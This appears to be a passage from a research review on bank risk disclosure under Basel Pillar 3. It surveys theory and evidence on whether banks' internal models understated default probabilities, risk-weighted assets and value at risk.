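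In this argument, a bank's losses are bad luck. If the bank chose the risks that led to them, insurance from other banks also protects it from the consequences of its own decisions, and the case for secrecy is weaker.

*Banks as Secret Keepers* (Dang, Gorton and colleagues, 2017) makes a more radical case. A bank deposit works as money because people accept it at face value without investigating the bank's loans. Suppose a saver has 10 and will urgently need 6 next year. A project costs 6 now and has a 60% chance of paying 15 in two years. If the saver buys shares in the project, he has 4 left in cash. Next year he must sell the shares to a newcomer who can tell whether the project will succeed. If it will fail, the shares are worthless and the saver is 2 short.

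A bank can avoid this by keeping the details secret. It takes the saver's 10, invests 6 and keeps 4. Next year the newcomer deposits another 10, and the bank pays the saver his 6. The depositors own the remaining 8 in cash and a share of whatever the project pays. If the newcomer knew the project would fail, she would not deposit 10 for a claim on that 8, and the saver would again be short. Secrecy has a drawback in this model too, because the bank has to lend less or promise its depositors less if its loans are risky enough to tempt an expert to investigate.

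This argument explains well why depositors might prefer not to know. It is a weaker defence of a bank that hides a failed backtest, because Dang and colleagues assume that the bank can't interpret the information it keeps secret. A holder of ten-year bonds also has much less need than a depositor for a claim that always trades at face value, but a bank can't publish its figures only to bondholders.

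The disagreement is sharpest in a crisis. Gorton and Ordoñez (2020) find in *Fighting Crises with Secrecy* that a central bank can prevent runs by concealing which banks use its emergency loans, because secrecy raises the perceived quality of banks in general. That year, the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from its Covid-19 stress tests. In response, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that anything short of full transparency risked instability. Both could be right, because emergency borrowers' names and stress test results are different kinds of information. The four-bank example also shows that the right amount of disclosure may depend on how bad the year is.

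### Overreaction to a published figure

Even people who interpret a published figure correctly may give it too much weight. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, cite the planned third pillar of Basel as a case where policymakers had stressed the benefits of disclosure. In their model, each person has some private information and sees a public signal, and wants both to act correctly and to act like everyone else. A bank's creditors are in this position because it is dangerous to keep lending to a sound bank when all the other creditors are withdrawing their money.

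Let $\alpha$ be the precision of the public signal, $\beta$ the precision of each person's private information, and $r$ the importance of matching the others, from 0 to 1. Each person gives private information a weight of

$$\frac{\beta(1-r)}{\beta(1-r)+\alpha}$$

If both sources are equally precise and creditors don't care about matching each other, they give their own research a weight of one half. With $r$ at 0.5, that weight falls to a third. Suppose a bank publishes a probability of default (PD) of 0.5% while its creditors' own research points to 1.5%. Creditors who weighted the two equally would act as if the PD were 1%. When they also want to match each other, with $r$ at 0.5, they act as if it were about 0.83%, although nobody has made a mistake. They give the public figure more weight because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it.

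A change in Argentina's credit register offers some evidence. Until 1998, the register shared lenders' assessments only of borrowers who owed more than $200,000. That year it announced it would add about 540,000 smaller borrowers. Goldstein and Sapra cite research by Hertzberg and colleagues, who found that after the announcement, lenders with bad news about one of these borrowers lent that borrower less. The lenders already had the news, so they were apparently reacting to the prospect that other lenders would soon have it too.

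Publishing less would not necessarily be better. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that more public information is harmful in the model only in very special circumstances. Under the model's formula, making the public signal slightly more precise can do harm only if private information is at least eight times as precise. Morris, Shin and Tong accepted in their rejoinder, again titled *Social Value of Public Information*, that the question was now how large the effect is. Few outside creditors can have information about a bank's loans that is eight times as precise as the bank's own report, so overreaction is probably a weak argument against Pillar 3. It is a better argument for accuracy, since an error in a published figure will affect behaviour more than the same error in private research.

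*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) shows that people respond more to public information when they benefit from acting alike. Goldstein and Sapra expect this effect to matter most for banks with short-term funding, assets that are hard to sell, and many small creditors.

### Managing to the published measure

In the earlier lending example, the bank chose prudent loans when lenders could see what it was doing. But if investors see only a summary figure, managers can focus on raising that figure instead. Goldstein and Sapra describe a model by Gigler and colleagues in which investors see a firm's profits but not the kind of project behind them. Suppose one loan portfolio earns 4 this year and 8 next year, while another earns 6 this year and 3 next year. Investors take high early profits as a sign of a good bank. If the bank reports every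 year and its managers care about this year's share price, they may choose the second portfolio even though it earns 3 less in total. If the bank reported only after two years, they would choose the first.

Published risk measures create a similar temptation. A bank can reduce its risk-weighted assets by switching to loans whose risks its model does not capture. Its published capital ratio then improves as the bank becomes riskier, and every figure in the disclosure template may still be correct.

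For stress tests, Goldstein and Sapra recommend that supervisors withhold the full details of their own models, so that banks can't tailor their preparations to them. Money and Banking's *An Open Letter to Randal K. Quarles* similarly argues that supervisors should reveal their scenarios only after the test. This defence isn't available under Pillar 3, because banks know the templates years in advance and supply the models themselves. Goldstein and Sapra's other remedy, publishing detailed exposures by asset type, country and maturity next to the headline result, suits Pillar 3 better. Readers could then see a bank moving into the kind of loan whose risk its model understates. Goldstein and Sapra also warn that when a bank can't describe its exposures credibly, more market pressure may just lead to more window dressing.

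### Predictions to test

If banks understate risk when outsiders can't check their estimates, two banks that lend to the same company should often report different probabilities of default, and the lower figures should come mainly from banks with little capital to spare. Honest disagreement would also produce differences, but they wouldn't be correlated with the banks' need for capital. Estimates from trading models should be less optimistic than those from credit models, because daily results reveal errors much sooner. Researchers can test the first prediction directly with confidential loan data.

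For disclosure to overcome banks' shading of their risk estimates, outsiders would have the harder task of identifying the optimistic banks before losses arrive, using published figures along with default histories or comparisons with similar banks. Low reported risk would also have to predict low losses. If reported risk falls after a bank adopts a new model but later losses don't, the published measure has become a worse guide to losses.

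Theories of risk-sensitive funding predict that disclosing bad news will raise a bank's borrowing costs, mostly on unguaranteed long-term debt, and that its managers will then reduce risk. If borrowing costs rose but lending did not change, that would support only the first prediction. Theories of secrecy and overreaction predict that short-term creditors will withdraw their funding, even when a published figure contains nothing new to them.

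## Studies with confidential loan data: were banks' models optimistic?

In every year from 2008 to 2012, companies that borrowed from large German banks defaulted more often than the banks' internal models predicted. Researchers know this because the German central bank gave them loan records that investors could not see. Similar American records show that banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates for the same borrowers than better-capitalized banks did, at least in the years just after the financial crisis.

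### One borrower, two estimates

Researchers have concentrated on probabilities of default (PDs) because they are easier to compare across banks than loss given default (LGD). If two banks give the same company different PDs, differences between their customers can't explain the gap. Loan contracts usually contain cross-default clauses, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on all of them, so both banks are estimating the probability of the same event. LGD for the same company may differ because one bank holds better collateral or is better at recovering its money.

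A difference between two PDs for the same company doesn't show which bank is right. One bank may know more about the company, or the two may weigh the same facts differently. Researchers also need default records for many borrowers to show that the estimates were optimistic. To establish a motive, they need to know whether estimates are lowest where a low estimate benefits the bank most. The method also excludes companies with only one lender in the data, including many small firms.

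### German loans moved to internal models

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, *Journal of Finance*, 2022) uses the German credit register, which records loans of at least €1.5 million. Forty-five banks in the register adopted internal models after 2007. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under internal models and others still under the standardised approach. The bank estimated probabilities of default (PDs) for both groups, because it had to show supervisors how a model performed before they would approve it. But a lower PD reduced the capital requirement only for loans already under an internal model.

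| Corporate loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Still under the standardised approach | Under internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Average PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average risk weight implied by the PDs | 59% | 49% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Loans under internal models had lower estimated probabilities of default (PDs) than the same banks' other loans, but they defaulted more often. The recession is unlikely to explain this, because the banks' PDs for the other loans matched actual defaults in 2008 and slightly overestimated them afterwards.

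Because the two groups contained different borrowers, Behn and colleagues also compared PDs for the same company in the same year. Banks' PDs were 22% to 29% lower for loans under an internal model. Correcting the median PD of 0.38% by that much would raise the capital requirement for unsecured lending from 5.2% to about 6% of the amount lent.

Banks awaiting approval might have made their PDs unusually cautious to please the supervisor, which would exaggerate the gap. That wouldn't explain why the PDs from approved models were too low compared with actual defaults.

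Behn and colleagues replaced the reported PDs with actual default rates and estimated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76% for the unsecured part of these loans. Most of the increase came from the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs. PDs in that group averaged 0.06%, but the default rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high.

Some of that gap would have appeared even with unbiased models, because sorting loans by reported PD puts many of the estimates that happened to be too low into the bottom group. The same sorting should put many estimates that were too high into the top group, yet that group's default rate was also above its average PD, by a factor of 1.2. The €34.7 billion figure is also rough because a PD should reflect a long-run average, and the five years included a severe downturn as well as a recovery.

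The bias came in mainly through new lending. The researchers found no significant change in PD for existing customers whose loans moved to an internal model. But by 2010, the PDs of loans made in the year after the reform underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more than the PDs of loans made in the year before it. A sudden cut in existing PDs would have attracted the supervisor's attention, while it would be harder to notice a loan officer leaving a worrying but unverifiable fact about a new customer out of the rating.

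### American banks in the same loan

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) studsies syndicated loans, which several banks share. US regulators collect data on large syndicated loans and, since 2009, have required some banks to report their own risk estimates for each loan. The sample covers fifteen banks, 14,870 loans and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013.

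For each loan and quarter, Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's PD was from the median PD of the banks reporting on that loan. Random differences would have averaged out over thousands of loans, but these didn't. The most optimistic bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median, and the most pessimistic bank's averaged 69% above it.

Banks with lower Tier 1 capital ratios (which count only the capital that absorbs losses best) tended to give lower PDs. A ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a PD about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, PDs at banks with little capital were as much as one percentage point lower than at banks with plenty. On a typical loan in the sample, cutting the PD from 1.5% to 0.8% would reduce the risk weight from about 90% to 75%. A bank that held only such loans could then report a capital ratio of 12% instead of 10%. *Banks'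 Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published article, has the same main result.

Unlike the German study, the American one compares banks with each other and not with later defaults, so it shows that some banks were more optimistic than their peers, but not that they were too optimistic. If the median bank was overcautious, a bank with estimates below the median might have been accurate. Some of the fifteen banks were also still in a trial period, when their PDs did not yet determine their official capital requirements. These banks gained nothing immediately from a low estimate, though they had reason to develop models that would help them later.

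### Understatement or honest disagreement

In the German data too, banks with less capital gave lower PDs to the same company in the same year. So did banks that depended more on lending for their income. The models of the banks with the most capital did not underestimate defaults.

Plosser and Santos tested whether this pattern could reflect caution rather than strategy, since a cautious bank might both hold more capital and expect more defaults. They compared each bank with itself over time and found that its PDs were lower relative to its peers' when its own capital ratio was lower, which a fixed level of caution can't explain. Lack of skill doesn't fit well either, because an unskilled bank should make errors in both directions.

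Another innocent explanation is that banks end up with the loans they are most optimistic about. Suppose three banks estimate a company's PD at 0.7%, 1% and 1.3%, and the true PD is 1%. The bank with the lowest estimate offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so the register records a PD of 0.7%. Every bank is honest and the estimates are right on average, but the recorded one is too low. This "winner's curse" would also explain why the German bias appeared in new loans.

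The interest rates are the best evidence that banks didn't believe their own low estimates of risk. A bank that believed a company was safer would have charged it less. Behn and colleagues found that loans under internal models carried higher rates than other loans, even to the same company in the same period. They conclude that the banks knew about the risk and left it out of the default probabilities they gave the supervisor. However, the interest data are sparser than the rest because the register doesn't record rates. The researchers had to infer them from repayment patterns and companies' accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 yearly observations, compared with almost 238,000 for loans under internal models. A bank may also charge more because the customer can't borrow elsewhere.

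The American study offers some support for this. The PDs of banks with little capital explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks set interest rates using information that their PDs left out. Only eight banks had enough data for this test. Plosser and Santos also looked at new loans where the bank was the syndicate's agent. The agent arranges the loan and has reasons to take part whatever PD it assigns, such as fees and its relationship with the borrower. The link between capital and PDs was even stronger for these loans, so banks' choices about which loans to join probably don't explain it.

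Both studies found less bias where outsiders had a benchmark. In the American data, the link with capital was weaker for publicly traded companies, which usually have public ratings. The German pattern was also weaker for the few companies with an external rating. This fits the theory of Kartik, Lee and Suen, in which better information from one source can make other sources more truthful if they face a penalty for falsifying.

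The evidence from borrowers' riskiness is less convincing. The risk-weight formula is steepest for very safe borrowers, so a small cut in their PD saves a lot of capital. Behn and colleagues therefore expected the most understatement there, and found it. Plosser and Santos used the same curve to argue that banks must cut a risky loan's PD by more to save the same capital, so they expected more bias on risky loans, and found that. Both results may be correct, partly because the German study compared PDs proportionally and the American one compared them in percentage points. But because the motive of saving capital could explain either result, the two findings give little support to the theory that banks acted on it.

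Newer American evidence points more towards honest disagreement. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026) examined syndicated loans from late 2014 to mid-2025, using reports that large banks file with the Federal Reserve. The median gap between the highest and lowest PDs that banks assigned to the same loan was 0.51 percentage points, about 90% of the median PD.

To see how much of this came from the models, the researchers estimated how much weight each bank gave to basic facts about a company, such as its profits and debts, when setting the company's PD. In the transportation industry, the weight on profitability differed by a factor of about four between banks. Each bank's weights were also very stable over time, as one would expect if the banks had different models. Banks that had worked with a company for longer gave it lower PDs, perhaps because they knew it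 better, though familiarity can also make a lender complacent.

Banks with little spare capital did not report lower PDs on average. PDs from banks with more spare capital departed further from what each bank's usual treatment of a company's accounts would predict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks were strategically understating PDs. Banks also seem to have at least partly believed their own figures, since those with the most pessimistic PDs were more likely to leave the loan within a year.

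The test for strategic behaviour could miss a constant bias, though, because Jin and colleagues calculated each bank's expected PD from its own past estimates. A bank that had always understated its PDs by the same proportion might look like a bank with a different model. They accept that they can't rule out bias and cite a 2025 study by Owens and Sokolowski that found signs of it by comparing banks' PDs with external ratings.

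Strategic understatement probably explains part of the German results, since the estimates were too low compared with actual defaults and the shortfall was greatest at banks that needed capital. For large American banks since 2014, honest differences in models and information look more important. Penalties may have helped there, since Jin and colleagues note that the Federal Reserve can respond to systematic errors by forcing a bank to hold larger loss reserves or by restricting its dividends.

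### Banks rating the same portfolio

Supervisors can compare banks by giving them the same list of borrowers to rate. AI developers could imitate this method with shared test cases. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) describes such an exercise, in which 32 large international banks rated governments, other banks and companies.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were. A bank that halves every estimated probability of default still ranks its borrowers in the same order, but needs much less capital. The Basel Committee estimated that such differences could move an outlier's capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, though most banks were closer to it.

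The estimates varied most for governments and least for companies. Governments rarely default, so banks have little data to check their estimates against. A government with a true PD of 1% a year has about an 82% chance of going 20 years without defaulting, and if it does, a bank that estimated its PD at 0.1% would have no default to suggest that the estimate was too low. The variation in estimates for governments is therefore little evidence of whether banks chose their estimates strategically, and without defaults it can't show which banks were optimistic. In a wider sample of more than 100 banks, the Committee found that most of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in the banks' assets.

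Under European law, banks with internal models report their results for benchmark portfolios from the European Banking Authority (EBA), and national supervisors must check every year for systematic underestimation (EBA, 2014). The latest results, based on data from the end of 2024, show that banks' PDs had moved closer together over the previous decade for some types of borrower, while LGDs showed no clear trend (EBA, 2026). Convergence makes banks easier to compare, but their estimates could still all be too low.

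There are some signs of that risk in lending to households and small businesses. Default rates on most of these loans have risen since 2022, and in some cases average PDs have risen by less. The EBA warns that the PDs may have become less conservative. It says one reason for the delay is that banks average defaults over many years and are slow to recalibrate their models. A model can therefore become optimistic without anyone at the bank changing it.

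The EBA report also compares the PDs that banks use for capital with those they use in their accounts. If banks understated PDs only to reduce their capital requirements, the capital PDs should be lower. But the median bank's accounting PD was 81% of its capital PD for company loans under the advanced internal approach, and 63% for mortgages. The accounting PD was higher in about a quarter of cases. This is only mildly reassuring, because capital PDs include minimum values and margins for error that accounting PDs lack. Banks also have a reason to keep accounting PDs low, since higher ones increase the losses they must recognise in advance.

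### What the models did well

Internal models can underestimate risk overall and still rank loans usefully by risk. In the German study, the models that supervisors had approved produced PDs that were too low, but they were better than the models awaiting approval at separating companies that later defaulted from those that didn't.

*The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights* (Bruno, Corielli and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 study by Barakova and Palvia that reached a similar conclusion. Estimates from internal models matched accounting measures of credit risk more closely than the fixed weights of the 1988 Basel accord did. Those weights were easy to beat for company loans, since the accord gave nearly all of them the same weight of 100%. But this is the right comparison if the alternative to internal models is a simple table.

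Bruno and colleagues compared European banks' RWA density with the riskiness of their assets as implied by share prices. They found no significant relationship on average, but a positive one among banks that used internal models. The relationship was strongest where banks applied advanced models to company loans, and it held even for banks with relatively little capital.

Advanced models, in which the bank estimates LGD as well as PD, also had the widest mismatch in the German study, with lower risk weights and higher losses than under the simpler version. The two findings are compatible because share prices can show whether riskier banks report more risk than safer ones, but not whether the whole group reports enough. If the models rank risks well but set the level too low, a regulator might do better to raise the results, for example with a floor or a multiplier, than to abolish the models.

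### What the researchers could see

Behn and colleagues needed the identity of each borrower, several banks' estimates of its default probability, and estimates for loans on which a low figure would not reduce the bank's required capital. These data let them rule out the obvious innocent explanations. Plosser and Santos needed several banks' estimates for the same loan, and the Basel Committee and the EBA had to ask banks to rate common portfolios. Pillar 3 disclosures include neither data on individual loans nor different banks' estimates for the same borrower.

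An outsider could now see part of the German result in template CR9, which compares a bank's PDs with later defaults. Outsiders would question a bank whose PDs averaged 1.8% while its default rates were 2.1% to 3.0% for five years. The bank could blame the recession. The researchers could reject that explanation because they also had the same banks' PDs for other loans.

Access to confidential data didn't guarantee that supervisors would notice optimistic estimates, either. German supervisors examined the models one at a time, which left them with fewer observations per test, and they didn't receive the interest rates on the loans. Investors had even less information, even after the research was published. Confidentiality rules prevented Plosser and Santos from naming the fifteen banks, so a bondholder who read their paper would learn that some banks' estimates were unusually low, but not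 which banks.

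## Studies of published figures: could outsiders detect optimism?

Investors trying to identify banks with optimistic models could use only annual reports, Pillar 3 reports and market prices. Researchers have since studied the same material for hundreds of banks. For lending models, they found signs of optimism in groups of banks, but little that would have shown conclusively whether a particular bank's models were optimistic. Trading models were much easier to check, though their worst errors became apparent only as the losses occurred.

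### Reported risk after a switch to internal models

RWA density is the simplest public figure to watch, because anyone can calculate it from two lines of a bank's accounts. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, tracked it at 115 banks in 21 mostly rich countries from 2004 to 2010. They used mainly annual and Pillar 3 reports to find when supervisors approved each bank's credit models, then compared density before and after approval.

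Density fell by about 2.9 percentage points on approval. For the average bank, that meant a drop from 51.5% to 48.6%, which raised its capital ratio from about 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

The Basel Committee had wanted internal models to reduce capital requirements somewhat, partly to reward banks for measuring risk better, so the fall alone doesn't show that the models were optimistic. Mariathasan and Merrouche set out four possible explanations for the fall and looked for a pattern in the public data that would distinguish between them.

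| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The bank moved into safer assets | No fall once the mix of loans is taken into account | Unclear for the average bank, but the fall remained at weakly capitalised ones |
| The old fixed weights were too harsh | Banks can hold less capital without becoming more fragile | Weakly capitalised banks cut their capital, and some that later failed had reported falling risk |
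| The models contained honest mistakes | More bad loans at the banks whose reported risk fell most | Bad loans rose at well-capitalised banks, but not at weak ones |
| The bank chose assumptions that lowered the requirement | Larger falls at weak banks and under lighter supervision | Larger falls in both cases |

The most worrying evidence comes from banks that collapsed or needed a rescue between 2007 and 2010. Those without internal models had reported rising risk beforehand, as one would hope, but those with internal models had not, and the weakly capitalised ones among them had reported falling risk.

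Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Few banks published a breakdown of their loans, so the test for safer assets had only 148 yearly observations. Mariathasan and Merrouche acknowledge that the finding on bad loans is also ambiguous, because a weak bank has good reason to delay admitting that a loan has gone bad. Their first definition of a weakly capitalised bank was so broad that it probably covered most of the sample, although stricter definitions gave similar results.

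Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that strategic modelling explains part of the fall. That seems right for the banks as a group, and it agrees with the German loan data. A three-point drop in one bank's density was a reason to ask the bank about it, but a reader could not have told which of the four explanations applied.

### Comparing reported risk with market prices

An outsider can also compare a bank's reported risk with the risk that investors see in it. Shareholders own whatever is left after a bank pays its debts, so their shares behave like an option on the bank's assets. Researchers can therefore use option-pricing formulas to estimate the volatility of the assets from the share price, its volatility and the bank's debts. Share volatility alone would be misleading, because heavy borrowing makes shares volatile even when the assets are safe.

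Vallascas and Hagendorff (2013), in *The Risk Sensitivity of Capital Requirements*, did this for 246 large banks in 41 countries from 2000 to 2010. They split their observations into a calmer half and a more volatile half:

| | Calmer half | More volatile half |
|---|---|---|
| Average asset volatility, per year | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Average RWA density | 60.1% | 69.9% |
| Minimum capital per 100 of total assets | 4.8 | 5.6 |
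| Minimum capital as a multiple of asset volatility | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Asset volatility was almost three times as high in the second group, but the capital requirement was higher by only 0.8% of assets. If yearly changes in asset values followed a normal distribution around zero, a loss large enough to wipe out the minimum capital would occur about once every 90 years in the less volatile group and more often than once every six years in the more volatile one. These frequencies only illustrate the mismatch between volatility and required capital, because real banks hold more than the minimum and their asset values don't follow such a simple distribution.

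The link was slightly stronger for banks under Basel II than for those still under the 1988 rules. The gain came mainly from banks with low-risk portfolios, which reduced their capital requirements when they adopted internal models. Banks with high-risk portfolios did not have to hold significantly more capital.

Vallascas and Hagendorff also found that banks with a larger cushion above the minimum ratio reported lower RWA for the same asset volatility. They interpreted this as suggesting that some of the cushion came from low risk weights. Part of the link may be arithmetic, since reporting lower RWA automatically raises a bank's capital ratio.

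*Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* (Acharya, Engle and Pierret, 2014) compared the risk weights in official stress tests with a measure built entirely from public market data. The measure estimates how much of its share value a bank would lose if the stock market fell by 40% in six months, and converts that loss into a risk weight. In the European test of July 2011, the rank correlation between the two sets of risk weights was −0.24, where 1 would mean the same order, and it was not statistically significant. The official risk weights were also unrelated to how volatile the banks were over the next six months.

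Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, ranked among the safest quarter of banks by official risk weight but among the riskiest quarter by the market measure. Governments had to bail it out three months after the test. Almost a third of its balance sheet was in risky government bonds, financed largely with short-term debt. Regulators allowed banks to give such bonds a risk weight of zero, so Dexia's low figure came at least partly from the official rules rather than from the bank's own models.

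The market measure starts from losses to shareholders, so it makes a bank with a lot of debt look risky even if its assets are fairly safe. In the 2011 test, the banks with the lowest risk weights also tended to have the least capital relative to total assets, especially among the 15 largest. Some of the disagreement between the rankings therefore reflects debt. Readers can still look for banks with both low risk weights and little capital relative to total assets, because these banks depend heavily on their risk weights being right.

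Both studies also use market prices as the benchmark. Investors can all be wrong at once, as many were before 2007, and a share price may already reflect the bank's published figures. A weak link between density and asset volatility shows that regulators' figures differed from investors' assessments of risk. Only later events, such as Dexia's rescue, can show which were more accurate.

### How reported risk can be lower and more informative

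Bruno and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had found weak links because they mixed two kinds of bank. Their sample covers 43 large listed banks in 17 European countries, which together held more than 60% of European banking assets. It has 298 yearly observations from 2008 to 2014, 243 of them from banks with internal models.

Density rose with asset volatility only among the model-using banks, by about 4.4 percentage points for each additional percentage point of volatility. Asset volatility averaged 1.25% in the sample. Yet the model-using banks also reported much less risk overall. After adjusting for size, lending and liquid assets, Bruno and colleagues estimated their density at about 42%, against 58% for the other banks.

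An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that we somehow know the density that each of four banks ought to report.

| Bank | Density its risk warrants | Density under fixed weights | Density under its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 28% |
| B | 50% | 56% | 35% |
| C | 60% | 61% | 42% |
| D | 70% | 57% | 49% |

The fixed weights are about right on average but useless for telling the banks apart, because they put very different borrowers in the same category. The banks' own models can use each borrower's accounts, repayment record and collateral. They rank all four banks correctly, but every figure is 30% too low.

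The models would help an investor choose between A and D, but they would badly mislead one who wanted to know whether D had enough capital. If D has capital of 5 per 100 of assets, its models produce a capital ratio of 10.2%, but the ratio its risk warrants is 7.1%, below the 8% minimum.

The ranking is reliable only if all the banks are optimistic to a similar degree. If D halved its warranted density instead of cutting it by 30%, it would report 35% and look like B. In a sample of 43 banks, the average link could easily survive a few such cases, so a positive result for the group doesn't rule out unusual optimism at any individual bank.

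Banks that adopted models may have had safer borrowers, so the 16-point gap between the two groups is not a measure of optimism either. The finding that fixed weights carry no information is less certain than the finding about models, because only 55 observations came from banks without models.

The link also held at weakly capitalised banks, but Bruno and colleagues defined such banks by their ratio of capital to RWA in 2008. Very optimistic models would have inflated that ratio, so a bank using them might have been classed as strong. Mariathasan and Merrouche avoided this problem by comparing capital with total assets.

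The benefit came mainly from models of company loans. Greater use of advanced models for household loans weakened the link. Bruno and colleagues suggest this may be because household models rely on pooled and largely backward-looking estimates.

Density was a poor indicator that a bank's risk was rising. Fixed differences between banks accounted for about 94% of the variation in density but only 56% of the variation in asset volatility, which changed much more from year to year. The bank's home country alone explained 77% of the variation in density. A reader who ranked European banks by density would therefore have largely been comparing countries, which differ in their borrowers, business models and supervisors.

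To do any of this, Bruno and colleagues needed to know how much of each bank's lending was under internal models, and for which kinds of loan. The banks had published these figures in their Pillar 3 reports, but in their own formats until a common template arrived in 2019, so the researchers had to extract the figures by hand and make them comparable. An investor could have done the same work in 2010, but would have had to repeat it for every bank and every year.

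### Which ratios gave a warning

An outsider could also skip the models and compare how well the published ratios predict bank failure. In an earlier version of their study, *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights. Evidence from 2007-10*, Mariathasan and Merrouche found that for banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted capital ratio predicted failure better than the plain leverage ratio when the risk of a crisis was low, but the leverage ratio was more reliable when that risk was high. A likely reason is that in ordinary years banks fail because of their own bad borrowers, whom risk weights can partly identify, while in a crisis supposedly safe assets lose value together.

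Vallascas and Hagendorff cite two older results that support the same conclusion. Risk-weighted ratios predicted American bank failures in the early 1990s no better than simple ones did. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found in 2009 that banks that needed government capital during the crisis had reported higher regulatory ratios over the previous decade than banks that didn't.

RWA still contained some information. *How Risky Are Banks' Risk Weighted Assets?* (Das and Sy, 2012) found that banks with higher RWA had lower share returns during the American and European crises, as expected if RWA measured risk. The relationship was weaker in Europe, where banks could use internal models. Among large banks, RWA mattered less than good asset quality and low dependence on wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from financial institutions and markets instead of ordinary depositors.

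The weaker European result seems to conflict with the finding that models made reported risk more informative. But the studies measured different things. Das and Sy looked at returns during crises, while Bruno and colleagues looked at volatility over seven years. Europe also differed from the United States in many ways besides its bank models. At the least, a reader in 2008 had no good reason to rely on RWA without also checking the leverage ratio and how the bank was funded.

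### Why trading models are easier to check

To judge whether a bank's RWA density is too low, an outsider needs some other measure of how risky its assets are. Value at risk (VaR) can be checked without one. A bank that doubles all its trading positions should report about twice the VaR, and its losses should still exceed that figure on 1% of days. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) stress that the expected number of these exceptions is the same for a cautious bank and a reckless one, so an excess of them points to a problem with the model rather than to the bank's appetite for risk.

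Daily trading results arrive sooner than loan defaults, and they come from almost the same portfolio that the model covered. A loan book can change a great deal before there are enough defaults to test its model.

The early studies mostly found that banks reported too much trading risk. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) was the first detailed test of models in use at large American banks. In *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, Manganelli (2001), an economist at the European Central Bank, summed up their answer as "very inaccurate". The estimates were too conservative, and the exceptions came in clusters.

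Fee income helps explain the caution. Suppose a bank reports a VaR of 10 million and earns 1 million a day in trading fees. If it counts those fees in its daily result, its positions have to lose more than 11 million before it records an exception. Manganelli added that supervisors penalize a bank for having too many exceptions but not for having too few.

The clusters are a different kind of error. An accurate model's exceptions should be scattered through the year. When several come within a few weeks, the model has probably been slow to adjust to a rise in market volatility. A bank can therefore have the right number of exceptions over several years and still underestimate its risk in volatile periods, when the estimates matter most.

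*Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found even more caution in Canada. The study reconstructed daily figures for the six largest Canadian banks from charts in their annual reports. Over 7,354 trading days, the banks should have had about 74 exceptions, but they had two. If daily results followed a normal distribution, the published VaRs were almost 50% higher than they needed to be. A higher VaR increases a bank's capital requirement, so the banks can't have overstated it to save capital.

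Both overstated and understated figures can still be useful for comparing banks. *How Informative Are Value-at-Risk Disclosures?* (Jorion, 2002) found that the VaRs published by a small group of American banks predicted how much their trading revenues would vary.

*The Level and Quality of Value-at-Risk Disclosure by Commercial Banks* (Pérignon and Smith, 2010) found that banks published more and more about their VaR between 1996 and 2005, but the figures did not become more accurate. The most popular method, historical simulation, gave very little information about future volatility. A bank using this method applies past market movements to its current portfolio and takes a loss near the bad end of the results as its estimate. After a calm year, the estimate stays low until the record includes some bad days.

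### Trading models at banks short of capital

Begley and colleagues asked whether exceptions were more common when a bank had more to gain from a low VaR. They read the public filings of 41 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. Only 16 commercial banks published enough detail at the 99% level to enter the main sample, which has 497 quarterly observations.

A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The last column below shows the rough error in VaR implied by the actual rates, assuming daily results are normally distributed.

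| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter | Implied error in VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 | 28% too high |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 | 15% too low |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 | 21% too high |
| Whole period | 0.54 | 2% too high |

The models overstated risk in the calm years and understated it in the crisis, when UBS, a Swiss bank, had 25 exceptions in a single quarter. These errors largely offset each other, so the models look almost perfect over the whole period.

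Sudden market movements would have caused some of this at any bank. But the exceptions were concentrated at banks whose equity had fallen. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity dropped by one standard deviation, it had about 1.2 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the sample average. They measured equity as a share of total assets because understating VaR would have inflated a ratio based on RWA.

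A bank that reports a lower VaR needs less capital now but risks a higher requirement later if it has too many exceptions. That penalty may take several quarters to arrive, and by then the bank may find it easier to raise money. In 2008 the average requirement based on VaR was about 4% of the banks' Tier 1 capital, and at one bank it was 13%, so the potential saving was modest for most banks but large for a few.

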